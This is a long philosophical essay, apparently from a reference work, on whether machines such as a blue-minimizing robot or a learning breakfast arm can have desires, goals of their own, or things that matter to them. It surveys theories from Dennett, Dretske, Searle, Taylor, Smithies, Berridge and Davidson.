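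Natural selection supplies such functions in animals, but the robot's function came from its designers, and anyone who holds this theory has to decide whether that is good enough. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, rejects any appeal to history. People attributed wants to animals for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution, and he thinks what matters is how an animal behaves, and would behave, in its surroundings. This argument isn't decisive, since people also recognised water for centuries before anyone knew it was H2O.

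Action-based theories may also leave some desires out. A person can apparently want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. No action of hers is suited to bringing about either one. Defenders usually answer that these are wishes rather than desires.

### Direction of fit

Suppose the woman at breakfast believes that the teapot is full, and then finds it empty. Her belief was wrong and she ought to give it up. If she had instead wanted the teapot to be full, finding it empty would not have shown that her desire was wrong, and she might have put the kettle on. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, an idea they trace to Elizabeth Anscombe.

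No definition based on this comparison is universally accepted. One causal proposal is that the world tends to cause true beliefs, whereas desires tend to cause a world that satisfies them. In Smith's version, roughly, a belief tends to go away when things appear otherwise, while a desire tends to stay and push the person to change things. But some beliefs survive contrary appearances. For example, someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still believes they are equal, even though one looks longer. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues for a normative account instead. Accounts of this kind hold that beliefs ought to conform to the world and that the world ought to conform to desires. The second "ought" needs careful interpretation, because in an obvious sense the world ought not to conform to a murderer's desires.

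On the causal proposal, even Alexander's robot has something like a belief and something like a desire. The camera reading changes to match the scene, as a report should. The threshold stays fixed while the laser changes the scene, much as an order to keep the blue below a certain level would. A thermostat's reading and setting differ in the same way. Direction of fit therefore helps distinguish states that work like beliefs from those that work like desires, but a machine can satisfy it too easily for it to show that the machine wants something.

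Some philosophers think that a single state, which they call a "besire", can have both directions of fit. The professor who said he did things "just because I ought to" may have been in such a state if his judgement about his duty also moved him to act. Cases like his are a problem for action-based theories of desire. John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon hold that judging something to be good can move a person by itself, without being a desire. If they are right, a tendency to act is not enough to identify a desire.

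### Goodness, attention and learning

Other philosophers draw the opposite conclusion from the link between judgement and action. If a parent goes to a school meeting only because she thinks it would be good to go, perhaps wanting to go is the same as believing it would be good.

David Lewis raised a mathematical objection to this theory. Suppose the strength of the parent's desire to go equals the probability, in her view, that going is good. In the decision theory that Lewis used, learning that she will go should not change how much she values going, so it should not change that probability either. Say she gives a probability of 1/2 to going and 1/2 to its being good, and treats the two as independent. There are then four equally likely cases:

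| | Going is good | Going is not good |
|---|---|---|
| She goes | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| She stays at home | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Now she learns something that rules out only the case in which she does not go and going is not good. The other three cases each have a probability of 1/3, so the probability that going is good is 2/3. But if she then learned that she would go, that probability would fall to 1/2. The theory requires the two probabilities to be equal, so it cannot hold for every rational person in every state of information. Some philosophers have replied by reformulating the theory, and others doubt that this kind of decision theory captures what matters about desire and goodness.

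Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid the objection by saying that to desire something is for it to seem good, which is different from believing that it is good. A patient can believe that a visit to the dentist would be good even if it doesn't seem good to her at all.

Nothing appears good or bad to Alexander's robot. Wei Dai's robot assigns blue cells a negative number, but it is unclear whether this amounts to their appearing bad to it. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, yet they don't seem to represent anything as good. If a philosopher relaxes the requirement that a desire represent something as good, so that rats can have desires, the numbers in Wei Dai's robot may have to count as desires too.

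On a good-based theory, the side module does want less blue, unlike the program, because it regards destroying blue things as a holy quest. But the module has no influence on the laser. The robot would then contain a desire that never affects its behavior, which is controlled by a program with no desires. This is odd, but the patients whose skin responded to larger sums of money, yet who squeezed no harder for them, may have been in a slightly similar position.

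Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which the thought of p keeps occurring to someone in a favourable light, so that her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of p. The robot has no desire of this kind, because its camera makes the same sweep whatever it has found before and doesn't respond to considerations. The module would have one if it kept returning to considerations in favour of its quest. The theory may focus on too narrow a kind of attention, though. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice news of the game and people talking about it, as well as reasons to hope for a win.

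Timothy Schroeder thinks we should study the brain to find out what desires are. He argues that the dopamine system is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and shifts of attention that we associate with desire, and that it produces a learning signal. On his theory, which develops an idea of Fred Dretske's, to desire p is to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning. Alexander's robot never learns, so on this theory it wants nothing. Suppose engineers gave it the breakfast arm's learning rule and a reward signal of 1 each time it registered that a blue object had gone. It would then have at least a simple version of what Schroeder requires, and after enough useless shots it would stop firing at the hologram.

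Schroeder's theory implies that a creature that could neither move nor feel might want sunny days, as long as it could represent them and learn in the right way. Many people find that hard to accept. Schroeder can reply that scientific discoveries about familiar things are often surprising. The dopamine-deficient mice are a harder case for him, since they could learn where food was but still starved without treatment. This suggests that the brain can do some reward learning without dopamine, and that dopamine matters for motivation beyond its role in learning. His definition does not mention dopamine, so it could still be correct, but his argument for it depends on what the dopamine system does.

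### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. We can take the physical stance, and use the system's composition and the laws of physics. It is often easier to take the design stance, and assume that the system will work as its designer intended. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains springs or a battery, but the design stance won't predict what the clock will do if it is filled with liquid helium. For more complicated systems, we can take the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act to get what it wants.

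Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer", and has desires too. He considers the objection that this would count the lectern he is speaking from as a believer. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it will not move. But we already knew it would not move, and we invented the belief and the desire to fit that.

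He also denies that desires exist only in an observer's interpretation. He argues that we can decide whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body as the stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They could predict each finger movement and still miss that countless other movements, or another person's voice, would have had the same effect on the market.

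The intentional stance works poorly for the blue-minimizing robot. If we assume that the robot wants less blue, we correctly predict that it will fire at a blue uniform, but we wrongly predict that it will attack the projector once it has had a chance to find out about the projector. The design stance predicts both cases correctly. We could say that the robot desires to fire at whatever looks blue, but, as with the lectern, we would be fitting the desire to what we already knew.

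Dennett would grant even a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but adds that they are hardly about heat, because the same device would control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other equipment. Similarly, if we replaced the robot's camera with a microphone, the same threshold rule would make it fire at loud noises.

Dennett would make the thermostat's states more definitely about warmth by adding to the device. It could have an eye that recognises shivering people and enough geographical information to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and it could buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without reorganisation. So although his test is about prediction, he thinks only a system with a complicated interior could pass it in an interesting way.

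### Is successful prediction enough?

Bennett supports Dennett's general approach but wants a stricter rule. He thinks we may explain behaviour by wants only if doing so unites actions that otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so we don't need to mention a desire for food. An animal that hunts rabbits responds to many different sights and smells with many different movements, united by the fact that each would probably get it food. Alexander's robot fails the unity condition for the same reason as the sea creature.

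Wei Dai's robot fails it too, because it behaves exactly as Alexander's does in every situation. If behaviour settles the matter, the two robots must want the same things or both want nothing. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* argues that behaviour does not settle whether a system is intelligent. Two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation, yet only one might be intelligent because they process information differently. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the character of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

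The inner difference between the robots matters when we ask what causes their behavior. We can change what Wei Dai's robot does by editing a single prediction, but Alexander's robot contains no prediction to edit. So "It fired because it wanted fewer blue cells" refers to parts that help select the shot only in Wei Dai's robot.

AI researchers have tried to turn Dennett's idea into a measurement. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes how Orseau and colleagues calculated the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". In a simplified version, suppose we begin with even odds between "this robot wants less blue" and "this robot runs a fixed rule". The probability that it fires at the hologram when it could have hit the projector is 1/10 if it wants less blue, and 1 if it runs the rule. After three such shots, the odds are a thousand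 to one in favour of the rule. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) develops a related measure of how far a system's behaviour fits the pursuit of a given utility function, and extends it to cases where the function is unknown.

The result depends on which goals we allow. If "fire at whatever looks blue" counts as a goal, the robot pursues it perfectly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no such measure is objective, because each one only shows how well a formal model fits a system. It extends this criticism to tests for goals in a system's internal states, since researchers still have to interpret those states. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) is more moderate, holding that if it is useful to treat a system as an agent, that is at least good evidence that it is one.

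A system's behaviour and inner states can also both suggest that it has a desire. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss software characters in a simulated town, each of which combines a language model with a written memory. One character, whose description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked them what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. These actions had little in common apart from the party, so they seem to meet Bennett's condition. The goal was also a sentence in the character's files, and that sentence helped cause the character's actions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such a system can have desires on most theories, except forms of functionalism that require a state to work as it does in human psychology.

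### What to add to the robot

The theories disagree about what the robot lacks:

| What a desire requires | Alexander's robot | Wei Dai's robot | What to add to Alexander's robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tendency to bring something about | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| A tendency to do what one believes will bring it about | No | Yes, if its prediction is a belief | Predictions of what each action will achieve, which help to select the action |
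| A state whose function is to produce the action | Only if design counts | Only if design counts | A suitable history |
| Something that appears good | No | Doubtful | A way of representing outcomes as good, beyond a trigger for firing |
| Attention to reasons | No | No | A process that keeps returning to considerations in favour of an outcome |
| Reward-based learning | No | No | A reward signal that depends on representing the outcome |
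| Success of the intentional stance | Barely | Barely | Several ways of reaching the same result, and sensitivity to new information |

Nearly all of these additions are changes to the robot's program, although some would also need more computing power. The exception is the function theory, which depends on the robot's history, and two robots with identical programs could have different histories. If lightning struck a scrapyard and by chance assembled an exact copy of the robot, the copy would have no designer and no ancestors, so its states would have no functions. On that theory, a machine's computing power and program don't determine whether it wants anything.

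The additions would also have different effects in the hologram room. If the robot had a reward signal, it would eventually stop shooting at the hologram, but it might never discover the projector. If it could accurately predict what destroying the projector would do, and gave blue a low score, it could shoot the projector on its first visit. Connecting the intelligent module to the laser might also lead the robot to shoot the projector, but the module could also decide that the quest was a mistake.

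Holistic theories, which include Lewis's functionalism and Donald Davidson's account of interpretation, require enough of these features but no particular one. They set no exact number, so a robot that acquired the features gradually might go through a stage when there was no definite answer to whether it wanted anything. Someone who thinks wanting requires a capacity for pleasure would say that a robot with every feature in the table might still want nothing.

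## Are a program's goals its own, and must anything matter to it?

Suppose engineers gave the blue-minimizing robot everything these theories require, and we agreed that it desired less blue. Someone could still object that the goal belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which had the robot built, or that the robot doesn't care whether there is any blue. These objections are independent. A girl may practise the piano only because her father wants a pianist in the family, and still cry over a wrong note. Conversely, a program might arrive at a goal that nobody gave it and not care whether it succeeds.

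### Lovelace's objection

The objection that a program's goals are not its own is older than electronic computers. Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer, but never finished it. In a memoir about the engine, Ada Lovelace wrote that it "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing (1950) quoted her remark and gave several answers.

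One of Turing's replies to Lovelace was that she had judged by the machines she knew. The Analytical Engine was universal, so if any digital machine can think for itself, the engine could have imitated it, given the right program and enough speed and storage. Turing doubted that this argument had occurred to Lovelace or Babbage.

Turing said that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He thought philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. One of his programs on the Manchester computer used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to predict the next output from the earlier ones.

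Surprising behaviour is poor evidence that a machine's goals are its own, since a coin toss can surprise us too. *Machine Intentions* describes an argument that a machine's agency is at most derived from its designer's, even when its behaviour surprises the designer. If a hotel manager tells a mechanical arm to serve whichever drink scores highest, she may be surprised when it serves forty cups of milk in a row, but serving the highest-scoring drink was still her idea.

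Turing's better answer concerns his learning machines, which would change their own programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He noticed that if a teacher can communicate with such a machine only through rewards and punishments, the number of bits the teacher conveys cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A manager who gives the arm 200 of them in a month has passed on at most 200 bits, so much of what the arm ends up doing must come from its original program and from the pots and guests it has dealt with. But the manager chose what to reward, so the purpose existed before the learning began.

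Lovelace's remark confuses where a goal came from with whose goal it is now. If people owned only the goals that did not come from outside, they would own very few. The woman in Leeds prefers tea because she grew up with it, and Turing asked who could be certain that his original work had not grown from a seed a teacher planted. Anyone who thinks the program's goals belong to its makers, but the woman's belong to her, needs to find a difference other than origin.

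### Searle and the user outside the machine

Searle argues that a computer's 0s and 1s exist only for whoever interprets them. He compares computers with chairs: we could find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they would function as chairs only if someone used or regarded them that way. When someone buys a computer, the buyer supplies the interpretation, so he asks who the user would be if the brain were a computer too. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he extended the point to functions in general. It is a fact that the heart pumps blood, but on his view we can say that pumping blood is what the heart is *for* only because we value life.

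On this view, the higher number does cause the arm to move to the teapot, but serving tea is the arm's purpose only in relation to the hotel and the guests. If an artist bought the arm and exhibited it as a moving sculpture, it could make the same movements without having the purpose of serving anyone.

Searle can accept that a homing torpedo would go on correcting its course even if everyone who launched it had died, because the corrections are causes and effects like any others. The disagreement is clearer when something goes wrong. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which a fault makes a machine behave otherwise than its designers intended, from errors of conclusion, which are possible only once somebody attaches a meaning to its output. Both count as errors only by a standard that the machine's movements alone don't supply. If a loose wire makes the arm pour tea on the carpet,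 this is a mistake because the hotel wanted the tea in a cup. When the woman pours tea on the carpet, she has failed at what she herself was trying to do, whatever anyone else wanted. So for a program to have purposes of its own, something about the program has to determine when it has gone wrong.

### Reasons that a system has learned

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) describes how learning could provide such a standard. In many thermostats, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a circuit, which turns on the heating. The strip has this effect because an electrician who knew that the bend indicates the temperature wired it to the furnace. What the strip indicates therefore helps explain why the heating comes on, but only because it gave the electrician a reason to wire the strip that way.

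Dretske contrasts this with a jay that eats a monarch butterfly, which is poisonous, and vomits. Afterwards the jay avoids butterflies that look like monarchs, including the viceroy, which birds can eat safely in his example. We can set out the explanation in steps:

1. A certain state occurs in the jay's brain when it sees a monarch's markings.
2. The jay eats the butterfly and is sick.
3. Because that state indicated the thing that made the jay sick, learning connects the state to turning away.
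4. The next time the state occurs, the jay turns away.

The state now controls the jay's movement because of what it indicated, not because an electrician wired it to do so. The jay's own history also now provides a standard of error, by which refusing a viceroy counts as mistaking one butterfly for another.

A learning arm could meet these conditions if it had a sensor that responds to the smell of roasting and nobody had programmed in what the smell means. After thirty cups, the arm has learned that fresh coffee usually follows the smell, and the sensor's signal now makes it move to the coffee. On Dretske's account, the arm has acquired a reason of its own, so if it responds the same way to a scented candle, the mistake is the arm's rather than the hotel's.

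This works better for something like a belief than for a goal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Dretske's theory, desires determine what will drive reward-based learning. Being sick was bad for the jay before it learned anything about monarchs. The arm learned its own way of getting fresh coffee, but fresh coffee counted as a success because someone at the hotel decided that a fresh cup would send the arm a reward signal of 1.

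Copying the program raises another problem. If the hotel installs the trained program in ten new arms, they will all go to the coffee when they smell roasting, though none has learned anything. On Dretske's account, only the original arm would then be acting on its own reason. That is hard to believe, since the same signal is the immediate cause of movement in all eleven. Dretske could reply that he was explaining how the signal came to control the movement, and that the copies have a different history. If so, ownership depends on history as well as on power and coding. Wanting also depends on history under the theory that defines desire by its function.

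### Who installed our goals?

Daniel Dennett replies that people did not choose their basic goals either. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987) he imagines someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has himself frozen until then. To protect the capsule, the sleeper designs a robot that can move it, find energy and avoid danger for four hundred years. He can't foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to make its own plans and deal with other robots that may compete with it. Dennett compares the robot to living things, which the biologist Richard Dawkins has described as survival machines for their genes. Dennett argues that if the robot's goals are merely derived from the sleeper's because it serves him, then our goals are derivative too because we serve our genes, and he accepts that they are.

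A critic can reply that only the robot's goals are second-hand, because the sleeper has purposes for it to inherit, while natural selection and genes have no purposes to pass on to a person. The difference between the robot and a person would then lie entirely in their histories. Imagine two robots with the same parts and program, one designed by an engineer and the other produced by undirected random variation and selection. By the critic's reasoning, only the second would own its goals, because nobody intended it to have any.

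People also depart from the purposes evolution equipped them for. A commenter on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities pointed out that people enjoy sex because it led their ancestors to reproduce, but they have it for the enjoyment and can use contraception to avoid reproducing. To explain why a couple using contraception has sex, we have to mention their enjoyment, not the replication of their genes.

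A goal doesn't seem to become a system's own just because it can guide the system against the interests of whatever installed it. Suppose the hotel gave tea a high number because it had ordered too much, and the surplus has since run out. The arm keeps serving tea, against the hotel's interests, and we would say that somebody forgot to update it. The arm would apparently lose nothing by switching to coffee, whereas the couple would lose something if they gave up sex.

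### Taylor on significance

Asking whether a program's goals are its own leads to asking whether anything matters to it. The philosopher Charles Taylor puts mattering at the centre of personhood. In *The concept of a person*, an essay from the 1980s, Taylor (2012) says that a person has a sense of self and a notion of past and future, holds values and makes choices. All this requires the person to have his own point of view and to be, in some sense, the origin of his plans and choices.

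In the essay, Taylor rejects the idea that strategic power distinguishes persons. On that view, people resemble other animals in their basic ends but are better at representing their situation and planning how to get what they want, so a planning program would have a little of what makes us persons. Taylor objects that this leaves out how things matter to an agent. We say a machine is working out the wages because wages matter to us, but food matters to a hungry dog whatever we think. People also care about things that have no counterpart in a dog's life, such as dignity. A guest may be ashamed of slurping his tea even when he is alone and expects no bad consequences, and being better at predicting and planning would not explain his shame.

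*Seizing the Hedgehog by the Tail* (De Sousa, 1988) quotes Taylor's further claim that putting the significance of something into words alters it. The man who is giving up coffee may have thought of his morning cup as a treat. Once he starts calling it a dependence, he may enjoy it less, and the craving that used to feel like an appetite may begin to feel alien to him.

De Sousa is sympathetic to cognitive science and calls Taylor perhaps its deepest critic. He thinks Taylor's position awkwardly implies that Taylor should stop attacking the programme and start building a robot, though he suggests a narrow way to avoid this conclusion. His notes quote a passage in which Taylor allows that a future neurophysiology might take over some of the purposive force of ordinary language. So Taylor is not objecting that a physical mechanism could never have a point of view.

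A programmer could imitate the effect of words on the man by giving coffee a value of 4 when the arm's memory labels it "treat" and 1 when the label is "dependence". Changing the label would change the arm's choice. But the man can wonder whether "dependence" is the right word. Finding out might take him years, and being wrong could damage his life. It is hard to see what would make either label right for the arm, except perhaps some fact about the arm's own condition.

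### Machines that don't give a damn

Hubert Dreyfus made a related objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), arguing that programs need their goals spelled out in advance, whereas human needs are often indefinite until something satisfies them. A man may be vaguely lonely, fall in love, and only then need that particular person. Afterwards he may say he had been looking for her all along, although he had no stored description of her.

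A learning program can do part of this. The arm could try a new kind of tea, receive a large reward signal and seek out that tea from then on, without ever having a description of it. But the designers chose what triggers the signal. Dreyfus thought that falling in love could change what counted as a satisfaction for the man, whereas nothing that happens to the arm over breakfast changes what counts as a reward for it.

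John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He was discussing language, and thought that nobody could really understand stories about people without a personal stake in how a life goes. Language models now discuss stories competently, which counts against his view as a claim about performance. It could still be true as a claim about what understanding is, but then we couldn't check it just by seeing how well a program discusses stories.

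The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden concluded in a lecture that robots will not take over the world because they don't care about anything. According to a summary on the blog Conscious Entities, her case rests largely on computers' lack of a social life. The blog's author objects that a child who somehow grew up alone would be odd but would still have motives. He also can't see why computers couldn't be social, since they can already interact with each other and with us.

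One of his readers agreed with Boden that a machine will not come to care by accident, and thought someone would have to program it to. He said the device on which people were reading the blog had more processing power than the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* but had shown no tendency to act like a worm. Another reader proposed that the program would need to represent its goals, compare them with actual and imagined conditions, and be drawn towards whatever fulfilled them better. He then added that it must weigh its goals against each other.

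He added this because of the *Sphex* wasp, which drags its prey to the nest and goes in to inspect before taking it inside. If an experimenter moves the prey a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects again, over and over. On this reader's view the wasp doesn't care about feeding its young, because it never sets that goal against the rest of what it is doing. (The story may be unfair to wasps, some of which give up the routine after a few rounds.)

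By this definition, a robot arm that weighed tea against coffee, and both against its battery level, would care a little. Boden would presumably deny this. People who share her reaction tend to think either that the arm has no feelings or that it has no life that could go badly, which are separate objections.

### Does something have to feel good?

Galen Strawson, who thinks feeling is essential to desire, imagines Weather Watchers, beings who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They cannot act and have no disposition to, yet it seems that one of them could want the sun to come out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Strawson thinks injuries may also have left some real people disposed to feel but not to act. The professor with auto-activation deficit doesn't quite fit this description, because he answered questions when asked, and it is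 unclear how much he still enjoyed.

In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies develops this into a definition. To desire something is to feel pleasure in it when you imagine it, or displeasure when you imagine not getting it, or to be disposed to have these feelings. He specifies imagining rather than believing because someone can desire a thing without being pleased to believe it will happen. Charlotte wants to watch a game of bossaball, a sport she once saw in a bar, but she loses all interest as soon as she believes that she will see it or that she never will, so learning that she was going to see a game would not please her. She still enjoys imagining the game, and Smithies identifies her desire with that enjoyment.

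Smithies supports the theory with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on any radio he sees is off. The man doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. He just has a state that makes him turn on radios. Quinn says this state may explain what the man does, but it gives him no reason to do it, even when doing it has no downside for him. Smithies thinks the man lacks a reason because he takes no pleasure in the thought of the radio being on. The blue-minimizing robot is in much the same condition as the man, and so is the arm, even though it has expected values and a learning rule. On Smithies's view, neither the robot nor the arm wants anything.

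Surprisingly, the theory implies that a man who enjoys daydreaming about leaving his family to live alone in the woods wants to do so. Smithies accepts this, but says the desire is much weaker than the man's desire to stay. Another example is Bob, who must walk a long way in the heat to buy beer and takes no pleasure in the thought of the walk. Smithies replies that we can take pleasure in something as a means, just as we can desire it as a means.

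This theory of desire has more trouble explaining why people act. Smithies allows that the Weather Watchers' feelings might have no effects. He also discusses a madman, adapted from David Lewis, who feels pain exactly as we do but whose wiring makes him prolong it. The man holds his hand over a flame even though, according to Smithies, he wants the pain to stop. If that is right, his desire does not explain what he does. On this theory, a desire may show what would be worth doing from someone's point of view without influencing whether they do it. A functionalist trying to explain choice will be reluctant to define desire that way.

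Conscious Entities raises a dilemma for anyone who thinks that people have motives because they have feelings, and that machines have no motives because they lack them. If feelings help to cause behaviour, they should have a place in a natural account of the brain, and machines could in principle have them too. If feelings cause nothing, it is puzzling how they could motivate anybody. Someone could reply that feelings do cause behaviour but only living tissue can produce them, though they would need to give reasons for that restriction.

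### Wanting and liking in rats

The psychologist Kent Berridge found ways to separate motivation from enjoyment in animals. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, and Berridge uses these reactions to measure what he calls "liking". He measures "wanting" by what the animals do to get something. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their reward systems stop seeking food, but they still lick their lips when an experimenter puts sugar in their mouths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this work as evidence against the philosopher Carolyn Morillo's view that pleasure is the release of dopamine.

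Wanting can also come without any earlier liking. In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats learned that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea, and they turned away from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that put them into a state of salt deficiency, which they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salt water again and had only ever found it unpleasant.

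Smithies could say that the thought of salt had suddenly become pleasant to the rats, and watching them nibble can't rule this out. He could also say that they were motivated without desiring anything, like the man with the radios. But the lip-licking isn't certain evidence of felt pleasure either, because rats still do it after surgeons have disconnected the brainstem from the higher parts of the brain. This is why Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks. The experiments do establish that the mechanisms that get an animal to pursue something are partly separate from those that respond to having it. The breakfast arm has a version of the first, and its reward signal is at best a minimal version of the second. Turing defined the reward signal by its effect on later behaviour, and remarked that the definition did not presuppose any feelings.

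In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers agrees that desire depends on pleasure but denies that pleasure has to be conscious. His example is the reward signals that deep parts of the brain receive from the gut after someone eats sugar or fat. He thinks pleasure represents adaptive value, or how biologically good something is for a creature, though the creature doesn't think of it in those terms. When we consider an option, the brain's valuation networks respond to the imagined outcome with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how we represent that outcome. Wanting tea, on this account, is representing having tea in a way that includes pleasure.

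It follows that a desire can be mistaken. Carruthers rejects the usual view of a desire's direction of fit, and holds that desires represent value correctly or incorrectly, as beliefs represent facts. Someone who craves a drink with artificial sweetener may be responding to it as though it contained sugar. (He grants that desires also include an urge to move, which does aim at changing the world.)

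If pleasure can be an unconscious representation that contributes to calculations of expected value, a program might have it. The arm stores a 5 for hot tea and uses it in that kind of calculation. But on Carruthers's account, the 5 would count as pleasure only if it carried information about what is good for the arm, and it carries information about the hotel's stock or the guests. It couldn't represent the arm's good accurately or inaccurately, because nothing so far has been good or bad for the arm.

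### A body that can fail

Supporters of the enactive view of mind, including Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson, think only a living thing can meet this condition. A bacterium must continually rebuild itself from what it takes in, or it ceases to exist. Sugar is food for the bacterium because its metabolism needs it, and examining the sugar alone would not reveal this. On this view, a living body sets its own standard of better and worse, whereas Searle thought a machine could get such a standard only from its users.

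In *Personhood as strongly valued*, a chapter defending Taylor's view of persons, Arto Laitinen concludes that a machine could become a person only by first becoming a living being. He reasons that persons live in a world of things that concern them, which machines lack.

Engineers have tried to give machines something like needs. In the 1940s the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, four connected electrical units that each had to keep a needle within limits. If a needle strayed too far, its unit changed its own settings at random until the whole system settled. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin showed how a learning program could derive its rewards from such limits. In a simple case with one bodily quantity, the rule is

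reward = (distance from the ideal level before)² − (distance from it afterwards)²

Suppose the ideal level for the arm's battery is 10 units. If the battery is at 2, three more units give a reward of 8² − 5² = 39. If it is at 6, the same three units give only 4² − 1² = 15. At 10, they would overcharge the battery and give 0 − 3² = −9. Although someone had to set the ideal level at 10, nobody has to set a fixed value for electricity, because its value depends on the battery's charge, as the value of bread depends on how hungry a person is.

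A functionalist will say that this is all bodily need amounts to, so self-maintenance can be coded. A reader of Conscious Entities argued that a robot vacuum cleaner's return to its charger is exactly analogous to hunger. Another replied that the cleaner is a clever arrangement of switches and "wants" electricity only metaphorically, as a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground. The first reader answered that stones, bacteria, dogs and people all tend towards certain states but differ in what fixes those states, and that human desires are also parts of control circuits.

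Enactivists object that the vacuum cleaner loses nothing when its battery goes flat. Someone can recharge it a week later and it will work as well as before, whereas a dog that has starved to death cannot be revived. In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, the neurologist who had reported on EVR, proposed building robots from soft materials that can be damaged and can sense the damage, so that the robots would have to look after themselves to keep working.

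In a cruder version of the proposal, one of two otherwise identical vacuum cleaners has a chip that destroys its memory if the battery runs out. The program contains no information about the chip. Both cleaners return to the charger at the same moment because their battery readings have fallen below a threshold. If charging matters only to the cleaner with the chip, then mattering does not explain what either cleaner does. For the danger to affect behaviour, the program must register it somehow, and the functionalist can then say that the registering explains the behaviour.

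Varela and Thompson could fairly object that a hidden bomb isn't a metabolism. A bacterium's activity produces the parts that carry it out, while the cleaner's activity produces a clean floor. A machine that rebuilt itself would be a better test. We could write down the procedure it followed, but a computer that only simulated the procedure wouldn't rebuild anything. The machine and the simulation would share a program, but only the machine would have a body to maintain. On the enactive view, this difference determines whether anything is at stake. If so, the power-and-coding claim is false about mattering, even if a program explains every movement.

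Survival can't be the measure of everything that matters. The woman at breakfast will live equally long on tea or coffee, and hunger strikers let their bodies fail for something they care about more. Some enactive theorists answer that habits and social identities, like bodies, must be maintained and can collapse. This is plausible, but it makes it less clear why a machine without a metabolism could not have such habits and identities.

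In *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood*, Laitinen (2007) allows that persons need not be biologically alive if they are sophisticated enough as agents or subjects. He mentions a living person whose organs are replaced one by one with artificial ones, and suggests that she could still have a life, in the sense of activity that she directs and could tell as a biography. If this happened to the woman at breakfast and she still minded when the hotel ran out of tea, then caring would not need a living body to continue, even if it may need one to begin.

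## Is the cause of an action also the reason for it?

The woman at breakfast wants a drink that isn't stale, and her hand moves to the teapot. If her desire explains the movement, something must connect the two. In the 1950s many philosophers, often under Wittgenstein's influence, denied that the connection could be causal. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they took this view even of "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude". They thought Gilbert's decision made sense of his kneeling but did not cause it. Donald Davidson changed most people's minds with a 1963 paper, which opens his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Philosophers now call the theory that grew out of it the standard theory of action.

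### Davidson's argument

According to Davidson, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, urges, moral views, social conventions and passing fancies. He calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason for the action. The woman's primary reason is that she wants a fresh drink and believes that pouring from the teapot will get her one.

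A reason explains an action only under certain descriptions. Davidson imagines flipping a switch, turning on the light, illuminating the room and unknowingly alerting a prowler. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. He flips the switch because he wants to turn on the light, but that is not his reason for alerting the prowler, which he does unintentionally.

His main argument is that people can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum, in *Action*, give the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that he can get one at Gus's. Suppose he went for the haircut. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

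1. Each pair of attitudes makes the trip reasonable from Larry's point of view.
2. Only the pair about the haircut explains why he went.
3. So an explanation by reasons has to do more than show that the action was reasonable.
4. What it adds is that the pair about the haircut caused him to go, and the pair about the soda did not.

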